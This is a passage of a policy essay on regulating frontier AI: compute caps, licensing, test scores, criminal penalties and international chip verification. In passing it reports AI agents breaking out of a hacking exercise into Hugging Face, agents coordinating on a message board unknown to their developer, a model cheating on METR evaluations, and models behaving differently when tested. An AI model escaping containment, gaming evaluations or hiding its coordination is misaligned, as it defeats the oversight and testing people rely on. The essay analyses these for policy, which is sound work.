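Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the chips for the 10²⁵ run would cost over $300 million, excluding the building and electricity. Renting them for a month would cost far less, but the chips' owner would have a record of it.

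The same treaty draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the treaty's approval rules begin to apply, but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit on chips therefore reinforces the limit on training, at least with today's methods.

A statute also has to specify which operations count. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of the arithmetic in training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but faster to process. Read literally, their 2023 treaty would count few of the operations in a modern training run. Hawley's bill avoids this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations" of any precision.

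A model's size can also mislead a regulator. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP counting only the weights in use, and 6 × 10²⁵ counting all of them. The lower figure is right because the idle weights do no computation, but a regulator who knew only the advertised size would put the model well over the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

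### Models already over the limits

Most of these limits would cover models that people already use, although the consequences differ a lot.

The 2023 treaty would have had the harshest effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the treaty's upper limit. GPT-4 was already on sale, and because the treaty bans possession and use, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it.

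Scher and colleagues set their upper threshold at the same number but ban only new training. They name two models that exceed it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download either model, and people could keep using them under the treaty. But no company could train a new model on that scale, so the best legal models would gradually become outdated.

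The American pause would begin at half of GPT-4's estimated compute, a level that companies had already reached in 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1, another model that anyone can download, has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the middle of 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. Cappelletti describes the pause as a halt to development, which suggests that companies could keep selling their existing models but not develop successors during the pause.

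Hawley's threshold exempts GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 but covers the largest models of 2025. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about half of Aguirre's total cap. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes giving customers access, so a company that kept selling a model above Hawley's threshold would probably have to submit it for testing. Developers now rarely publish training compute figures, and some models from 2026 may already have passed 10²⁷ FLOP.

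None of the drafters can show that danger begins at the cap they chose. Scher and colleagues set a low cap because setting it too high could be disastrous. Aguirre's cap is high because he wants it to stop only a runaway to superintelligence. He expects that a cap would not prevent a dangerous AGI "unless it is quite low", and he relies on liability and licensing to prevent one.

### How fast a fixed cap goes stale

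The main objection to any of these numbers is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, by improving the model's design, the training procedure and the data. A cap that was strict when it became law therefore allows more capable models every year.

Scher and colleagues accept the objection and use a well-known estimate of the rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a developer would need 1/27 of the compute for the same performance, or 1/216 if the rate were sixfold a year.

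The next table applies four possible rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, which the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need three years from now to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | What a 10²⁴ run would then match, in today's compute | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 year |
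| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 67 days |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 days |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 hours |

Published estimates span this whole range. The lowest comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' margin of error runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is just outside it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The highest row is the low end of an estimate by Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives between 16-fold and 60-fold for models released from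 2023 to 2025, though he presented it as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues counted only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher compared finished models on a set of tests, so his figure includes the later rounds of training and whatever the newer models learned from the outputs of larger ones. He also measured how little compute developers need to catch up with a level already reached, which is easier than getting there first. His measure is more relevant to a cap because the worry is that someone will reproduce a forbidden model with a legal amount of compute.

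Gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. Through small experiments and a survey of other work, they accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

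If some improvements pay off only in very large runs, a law that forbids those runs keeps developers from benefiting from them, which strengthens the case for a low cap. A global ban would also stop anyone from training larger models for smaller ones to learn from, although existing large models would remain. Scher's 16-fold figure is therefore probably too pessimistic under a cap. But the threefold figure is not a safe assumption, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and leave out the later stages of training, where much of the recent improvement has come from.

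Peter Barnett, another of the treaty's drafters, concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even though researchers need chips for their experiments. His *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap as strict as eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them.

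Progress can also jump well ahead of its average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, so a regulator who lowered the cap threefold each year would have immediately fallen about two years behind. Scher and colleagues also worry that methods quite different from today's might need far less compute and make the cap irrelevant.

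### What a cap on training misses

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, and in August it released GPT-5, which was clearly the better model. According to Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. A cap on training compute set between the two would then have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable GPT-5.

According to Epoch, OpenAI had found a better use for its chips. It put more compute into later rounds of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, instead of enlarging the first stage. Epoch expected these rounds to require a lot of compute too, and OpenAI to return to larger totals. The episode is therefore weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering, but it shows that ranking models by training compute, as a cap does, can put two models from the same company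 in the wrong order.

The later rounds of training also make operations harder to count. The rule of thumb assumes that a model processes each piece of text once and learns from it. When the model practises on problems, it may write thousands of attempts, most of which the developer throws away. Each token it writes takes about two operations per weight, even if the model never learns from the attempt. A law that limits "training" has to specify whether these operations count, or developers will exclude them by calling them something else.

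Compute can also improve a model's results after training has ended. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7 per cent at a modest compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute per puzzle, although its training compute was the same in both tests. Scher and colleagues mention OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that their focus on training may prove inadequate.

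Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, is even harder to cap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek further trained Qwen2.5-32B, an existing model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's larger model R1. The new model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various tests. Assuming the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table of proposals, including the "Danger Threshold" of 2023.

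But the run needed so little compute only because it built on earlier training runs. Alibaba had trained its model on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether DeepSeek's small model exceeds a cap depends almost entirely on whether the law counts the compute used to train those earlier models.

### Repairing the cap

A legislature could make the cap fall on a schedule. Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous AI to require less compute over time, partly because people would discover better ways of prompting models. They wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Hawley's bill is less flexible. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would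 have to approve it.

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² within three years to offset threefold annual progress. After two annual cuts, the cap would prohibit training a model on the scale of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Each tenfold reduction in the starting cap would offset about two years of progress at threefold a year, but only about 15 months at sixfold.

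Low caps also stop harmless work. The American company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that helps scientists design proteins, with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. ESM3 can't run a company or overthrow a government, though some people worry about the misuse of biological models. Scher and colleagues promise exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars, and ESM3 might qualify. But an official would then have to decide what counts as specific and safe, and a numerical cap was supposed to make that sort of judgement unnecessary.

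The treaty's lower threshold would affect far more people. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $20,000 to rent at $3 an hour. Many university groups could afford that, but they would need approval for such a run under the treaty. Inspectors would also check that they used only approved methods, even though much of their work is trying out new ones.

To deal with distillation, the law could add up the compute of a model and all its ancestors. Aguirre's cap applies to the "total compute going into any AI model output", which seems broad enough to include a larger model that supplied the training examples. But R1 is already over the 10²⁴ line. If all the compute behind it counted, a hospital that adapted it to summarise medical notes would be breaking the law, even though the adaptation might take one chip a few days. Exempting small adaptations would also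 exempt DeepSeek's distilled model.

Aguirre's other cap, on running speed, covers the compute that developers use after training. His limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would allow a model with 100 billion weights to process half a billion tokens per second. This could restrain a very large cluster of AIs working together, which a cap on training would not cover. But it would not have restricted the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If all 1,200 had run on a model of that size at 100 tokens per second each, they would have used about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a fortieth of the lower threshold at which Aguirre would require a report.

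A much lower speed limit would also restrict popular chatbots, because millions of people asking for recipes can use more compute than a small group of agents planning an attack. Aguirre applies the limit to a system of *connected* networks, which would exempt separate conversations, but the regulator would then have to know which copies are in contact. OpenAI did not know about its own agents' message board until after the attack. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

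They would rather restrict the research that makes compute caps outdated, which means forbidding some scientists to look for more efficient methods. They acknowledge that this is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that if the compute needed keeps falling threefold a year, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could or should monitor home computers.

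## Licensing, capability tests and penalties within one country

Most AI systems fall between the small models that nobody wants to restrict and the superintelligence that the bills would ban. A large training run may produce a model that is good at translation or one that is good at breaking into computers, and a regulator can't tell which from the number of operations used in training. Under licensing, a developer may not train or release each such model until an official has examined and approved the plans or the finished product. Governments already regulate medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors this way.

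### Who applies, and when

Under the American bill, nobody could apply for a license at first. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause on models above the compute threshold would start immediately and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause has no fixed end date, so Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the staff.

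Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department and approval for each model. Roll Call reports that the company would submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. If the department judged a system dangerous, it could order the company to modify the system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide. A company could normally challenge a refusal in federal court, but its model might be out of date before the judge ruled.

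Approval at release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The American bill covers internal use through its ban on precursor traits, and Sanders and Casar want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". But the published accounts describe no separate approval before a company uses a new model internally. Adding one would be awkward, because developers save and test many unfinished versions during a single training run, and having an official approve each one would delay the work for months. Licensing the place where the company runs its models would be more practical. The regulator would check that the test environment was sealed, and return unannounced to check again.

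ControlAI's British draft would not require licences. The Home Secretary would instead prescribe precautions for developers, such as removing material that teaches a listed skill from training data and not rewarding a model for using such a skill during training. Before issuing the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces a specific threat and why the rules go no further than necessary. Inspectors could enter business premises and test models there. Developers would avoid the paperwork of an application, but a cautious company would have no way to get its plans approved before training. It could take every precaution and still be accused of recklessness afterwards.

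In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes tiers of regulation that get stricter as systems become more capable. A developer in the lowest tier would only have to notify the regulator, while one in the highest would have to give numerical guarantees of safety, security and controllability before starting development. Independent groups and agencies would audit the developer's evidence.

Aguirre expects such a system to take time to build, so he would begin with liability, which courts can apply without a new agency. A company whose AI system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would pay for any harm the system caused, even if the company had taken reasonable care. A victim could recover the full sum from any one of the companies responsible, and executives would be criminally liable in some cases. If a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or had adequate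 safeguards, the ordinary rules would apply and a victim would have to prove fault. Judges could also order companies to stop work that endangered the public.

Liability is a weak safeguard against disasters that cause more damage than a company can pay for. The American nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a major accident, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 to get companies to build reactors. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters and wants regulation to do it instead.

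The existing federal process is much weaker than any of these. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The administration has ruled out mandatory licensing.

| | American bill | British draft | Aguirre's plan | Process of June 2026 |
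|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | companies that build or sell advanced AI | developers of AI systems | developers, by tier of capability | developers that volunteer |
| Before training | company submits plans | company takes prescribed precautions | from notification to full guarantees | no requirement |
| Before release | department approves | no approval | regulator licenses after audits | company may share the model |
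| Who decides | new federal department | Home Secretary, by notice or order | regulator | the company |
| If the answer is no | no release; orders to modify or disable | order to stop the activity | no development or no release | no power to refuse a licence |

Hawley's U.S. Senate bill takes a position in between, requiring companies to take the federal tests but not to pass them. The companies disagree about whether a bad result should have consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block a release, with Anthropic's, in which the government could block or reverse one, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can with aircraft.

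### What a test score would decide

A test score seems to be the simplest evidence for an official deciding whether to grant a license. Two results from 2026 suggest that much would depend on the detailed rules for testing.

In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes successfully half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

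If the law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would need one on the two higher figures but not on the lowest. With a threshold of 160 hours, about a month's work, it would need one only on the highest. If time horizons doubled every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours would equal about 18 months of progress. The choice of scoring method could therefore matter more than the choice of threshold.

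The legislature could write a scoring rule into the law, but it is hard to say which rule would be right. A model that gets the answer by breaking the rules of the exercise has failed the task, so a company would say its horizon should go down. But a regulator who worries about losing control should find that model more alarming than one that followed the rules.

The other case is GPT-6 Astra, which the ARC Prize Foundation tested in September on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. A licence threshold of 80 per cent would have applied to Astra only if the test used the second harness.

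The higher score is the better guide to what the model can do, since customers can use OpenAI's tools too. But someone may publish better software a month after the regulator exempts a model, and the same weights would then score above the threshold. The law could require a safety margin and a new test whenever the tools improve, but then no exemption would be final. Even a perfect score on this test would not prove that a model exceeds human ability, as the American definition requires, because people can solve all the puzzles.

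These difficulties are worse for granting a licence than for refusing one. A test can show that a model is able to break out of a sealed environment, but a model that doesn't break out may have had too little time or the wrong tools. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The British draft deals with a simpler form of cheating, in which the company learns the questions and trains the model for them. Under the draft, an inspector could forbid the company to watch or record the evaluation, and the government could publish only general conclusions.

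A threshold can still be useful for deciding who has to apply for a licence. An error there means that a harmless developer fills in some unnecessary paperwork, or that a borderline model gets through until the next test. Treating a low score as permission to release is much riskier.

### Making the developer prove safety

The alternative is a safety case. The developer makes a specific claim, for example that a model cannot copy itself out of the company's data centre, and sets out the evidence for it, including what would happen if each safeguard failed. Auditors look for flaws in the argument, and the regulator grants the licence only if it is convinced. This makes the developer responsible for resolving doubt. If nobody can agree whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11 hours or 270, the company has to explain the cheating before it gets a licence, whereas a test threshold would leave both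 sides arguing about whether the law applies.

An AI statute must specify whether an application is approved or refused when the regulator doesn't respond in time, because an overworked department will miss deadlines. In 1960 American drug law defaulted to approval, so a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept finding the application for the sedative thalidomide incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962 to require explicit approval for new drugs.

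A safety case can be unreliable because its author wants the licence. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paper exercise. A safety case for OpenAI's hacking exercise in July 2026 would presumably have described the environment as isolated, because the company believed it was. To check that claim, an auditor would have had to try to break out of the environment.

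Numerical guarantees of the kind Aguirre wants at the top tier are much harder to provide. If a model completes *n* independent test runs without a dangerous failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out a rate above roughly 0.3 per cent, but a model used a million times a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily at that rate. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which may be impossible to ensure for a new and more capable model.

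Aircraft makers meet a far stricter standard. For a large airliner, they have to show that a catastrophic system failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Since no manufacturer can test a prototype for that long, engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts and how the parts depend on each other. AI developers cannot do the same for a model, because nobody fully understands its weights. A strict regulator would therefore have to refuse nearly every application at the top tier, at least for now. Supporters of a ban would be content with that, but they should admit that such a licensing system would in effect be a ban.

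### Prison, dissolution and destruction

Under the American bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law with the same maximum punishes people who willfully take part in, or knowingly support, the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power. Unlike that law, the AI bill would also punish reckless violations, which Schlangen objects to in Reason. According to Tom's Guide, the criminal penalties apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals who don't work for a company, so an ordinary engineer at a laboratory may not be the main target.

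Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution, a cancelled charter and a permanent end to business. A later Tom's Guide article on the bill mentions loss of authorization to operate and forfeiture of intellectual property and assets. The difference could matter a great deal for a company like Google, which would have to stop building advanced AI if it lost only its charter from the department, but could keep its search engine. Dissolving the company would deprive the public of services that have nothing to do with the offence, which is a good reason to doubt that any court would order it.

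The British draft is harsher on people and more measured with companies. Individuals could get life. A company could pay the greater of £18 million and 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, plus a daily fine if it carried on. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that comes to £2 billion, and up to £2.7 million a day. Failing to take the prescribed precautions would bring a smaller fine that ministers would set. (The draft attaches it to clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9), so somebody will have to correct the numbering.)

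Both texts provide for destroying the banned system. The American department would supervise this. In Britain a court would order everything relevant to the offence forfeited and destroyed, including weights, backups and hardware, unless investigators needed it. Officials can watch a company crush its chips, but they can't be sure no copy of the weights survives. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive.

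Anyone who challenged the American ban as too vague could cite a 2015 US Supreme Court decision. The court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to say how much risk was enough. Defendants would surely compare that phrase with the AI bill's "could lead to" superintelligence. The sponsors could reasonably answer that the court objected to judging the risk of an imaginary typical crime, and accepted that juries can judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor could also point to the bill's list of traits. But juries would lack the common experience they use to judge whether a driver was reckless, because no one has seen an ordinary model lead to a superintelligent one.

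ControlAI's draft makes recklessness easier to prove. If a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk. If the developer also broke a relevant precaution, that is normally enough to establish recklessness. An individual can avoid liability only by proving that they lacked intent, had no reasonable way of knowing, and took all reasonable steps. These rules are clearer than a recklessness standard alone, but they leave little room for honest surprises, which are common in AI training.

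Such rules could also discourage testing, because a company that tests for hacking ability and finds it creates evidence that it knew the risk, while one that never tested can plead ignorance. The British draft partly addresses this by requiring ministers to set up a self-reporting regime, so that people who took the prescribed measures would not be afraid to disclose accidents, and another regime to protect whistle-blowers. A law could go further by making the tests compulsory, so that failing to test would itself be an offence.

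Fear of prosecution would still stop some lawful work. A hospital's software supplier that wants a model to find security flaws may drop the project rather than risk 20 years in prison, even if its lawyers think a conviction unlikely. The department could reduce this fear by giving binding answers in advance about whether a project is legal, as the American tax authority does for companies planning an unusual transaction. Britain's draft would need a regulator with the power to do this.

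Licensing also lets legislators reserve the heaviest penalties for acts that are easy to define. Common Dreams reports that Khanna's planned bill would punish developers who switch off a model's safeguards, shutdown controls, containment or activity logs, or who knowingly release a system without approval. A jury can decide whether someone switched off the logs without deciding what superintelligence is. The ban on superintelligence itself could then be enforced mainly through orders to stop, with prison for people who disobey them. Prosecutors could use these penalties more easily than a 20-year sentence for building superintelligence.

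### Incumbents, expertise and open models

The most common economic objection is that big companies can afford a licence and small ones can't. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, raised this objection to a different AI bill, by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. It argued that established developers might cope with licensing and compliance costs, but startups would fare worse and American products would fall behind foreign ones.

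Nuclear licensing supports the objection. The American company NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application for its small reactor, and the regulator took from 2017 to 2023 to certify the design. Drug regulation is more encouraging. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a full application for a new drug, but it waives the fee for a small company's first one. Many small firms develop new drugs, although they often sell them to a larger company before the expensive trials.

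Whether licensing AI would burden startups depends on where the threshold lies. At $3 an hour per chip, a developer that trained a model at the American threshold would spend about $21 million on rented chips alone. A startup that can spend that much can probably afford a modest licence application, and most startups train nothing so large. But if the threshold falls every year to keep up with better methods, it will eventually reach firms that cannot afford a compliance department.

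Capture can also mean that the regulator comes to serve the industry. The FAA, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software from the FAA. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Casar opposes relying only on auditors paid by the companies and wants a federal agency like the one for nuclear power. Khanna would place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory and have them report directly to a new agency. This has a precedent in the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at American nuclear power plants.

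The American bill also departs from the nuclear precedent by giving the regulator less independence from the president. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s because its predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners run it for fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Sanders and Casar instead propose a cabinet department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that this could politicize decisions about which systems may proceed. A commission would be a better design, though it would not guarantee independence, since Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025.

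Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, objects that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the developers to understand the technology. This is true, but members of Congress did not understand pharmacology in 1962 either. They created a legal duty and left the science to the FDA. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has been testing companies' models before release since 2024, so officials can acquire the skills. Keeping those officials is harder when laboratories pay several times a civil servant's salary. A regulator without enough experts will hand the work back to the company, as happened with the 737 MAX. A statute that promised a thorough review of every advanced model without funding the reviewers would risk the same result.

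Developers who publish their models' weights have the strongest complaint about licensing. A company that runs a model on its own servers can promise the regulator to watch for misuse and to switch the model off if something goes wrong, but a developer that has published the weights can't, because anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. The United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after its second crash, whereas no regulator could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand more evidence of safety before an open release, and much of the burden would fall on the universities and small firms that build on open models.

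A staged licence would help a little. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers, and would publish the weights only after outsiders had tested a version with the safeguards removed. American aviation law has a comparable experimental category, which lets amateurs fly aircraft they have built but restricts where and how they use them. Such restrictions would be harder to apply to published weights, which people can quickly copy in huge numbers, than to a single aircraft whose owner can obey them. An open licence would therefore suit only models that the public could tolerate in anyone's hands.

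## Checking other countries' chips and data centres

A regulator can search a company's offices and prosecute its managers only in its own country. A government that has stopped large training runs at home needs other ways to check whether rival countries have stopped too. If the rule is a compute cap, the government has to find out how many AI chips each rival has, where they are and what they are computing.

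### Counting chips at the factory

The best place to start counting AI chips is the factory, because very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitors would follow every AI chip from the production line to its installation in a declared data centre. A plant they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

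No international body checks countries' chips yet, but outsiders already make rough counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from the makers' revenue, typical prices and analysts' reports. Most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, which is accurate enough for following the industry but far too imprecise to show that one chip in a hundred is missing. Inspectors with access to the makers' ledgers and serial numbers could count far more accurately. The makers would dislike sharing their ledgers, which show who bought what and at what price.

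Inspectors would also need to check the processors that a chip plant scraps as faulty. A silicon wafer holds roughly 60 large AI processors, and some are always faulty. If a plant processed 1,000 wafers and reported that 70 per cent of the processors worked when 80 per cent did, about 6,000 working processors could leave the plant unrecorded. The treaty draft deals with the same problem later in a chip's life by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

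### Registering the owners

A chip's first buyer may have resold it, so Scher and colleagues propose that governments register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would record each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and network connections, and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would then compare the register with sales records and investigate any serial number that appears in Nvidia's ledger but in no country's register.

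A few companies would supply most of the entries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller owners would take longer to find. The treaty's drafters want clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the rest to take two years, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to register everything. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a larger monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

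This register is only a proposal, and governments would find it more intrusive than an audit of sales because it would show a rival all of a country's AI computing capacity, including the army's. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, published in June 2025, describes a less intrusive system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and cloud companies would check that it had done so before renting it the chips. The board's scientists considered this already technically feasible, but noted that developers can get around location-based checks by renting chips in another jurisdiction.

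### Looking from outside

Countries can use satellites to check a register without anyone's permission. A large data centre needs substations and often its own transmission lines, and it needs cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat. All of these are visible from above, and the heat shows up in infrared images.

Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Nobody has tested these judgements by hiding clusters and having analysts search for them.

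Public researchers already do some of this work. *Largest AI Data Center* had located 5.2 million working H100-equivalents by 31 March 2026, or 26 per cent of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. It concentrated on the biggest sites, so the remaining chips were not necessarily hidden, and many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres outside its focus. Still, it would be unwise to expect satellites to account for the whole stock.

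Power use can also be misleading. An aluminium smelter may use as much electricity as a big data centre, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter to check that nobody has filled it with chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it is harder to estimate a building's computing power from its electricity use if it contains a mixture of old and new chips, or of AI chips and ordinary ones.

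### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors inside the building can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone removes or alters a chip. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of a site's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes comparing the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms of undeclared chips.

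All this equipment exists, and governments would mainly have to agree to let foreigners use it. That is a lot to ask, because a camera pointed at a rack of chips also shows how the owner has arranged and cooled them, and an inspector walking through the building will see even more.

### Reports from the chips themselves

A chip can help show where it is. A verifier's server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal gets there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

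Location reports from chips would help to catch smugglers. If a company in Malaysia bought 500 chips and they stopped responding from anywhere near Malaysia, an inspector would know to question that company. But a capable state might extract the chips' keys and use other machines to fake the missing chips' responses. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software for locating chips. Scher and colleagues would use such reports mainly against private smugglers, because owners can decline to update chips they already have.

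Chips that report what they are computing are further away. The UN board found no consensus on whether they could work between rival states. Expert estimates ranged from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility". Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that would withstand a state that feared being caught. They had seen little progress by late 2025. They hope that, once the technology exists, technicians could fit it to existing chips in another year or two, provided the chips' locations are known.

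A quicker option is to attach tamper-detecting meters that record how much power each chip uses and how much data it exchanges with other chips. The board warns that these meters cannot show what the chips are computing.

The countries would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of a reporting device from Huawei. The board therefore recommends that several countries audit the hardware and software together.

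### Checking the declared work

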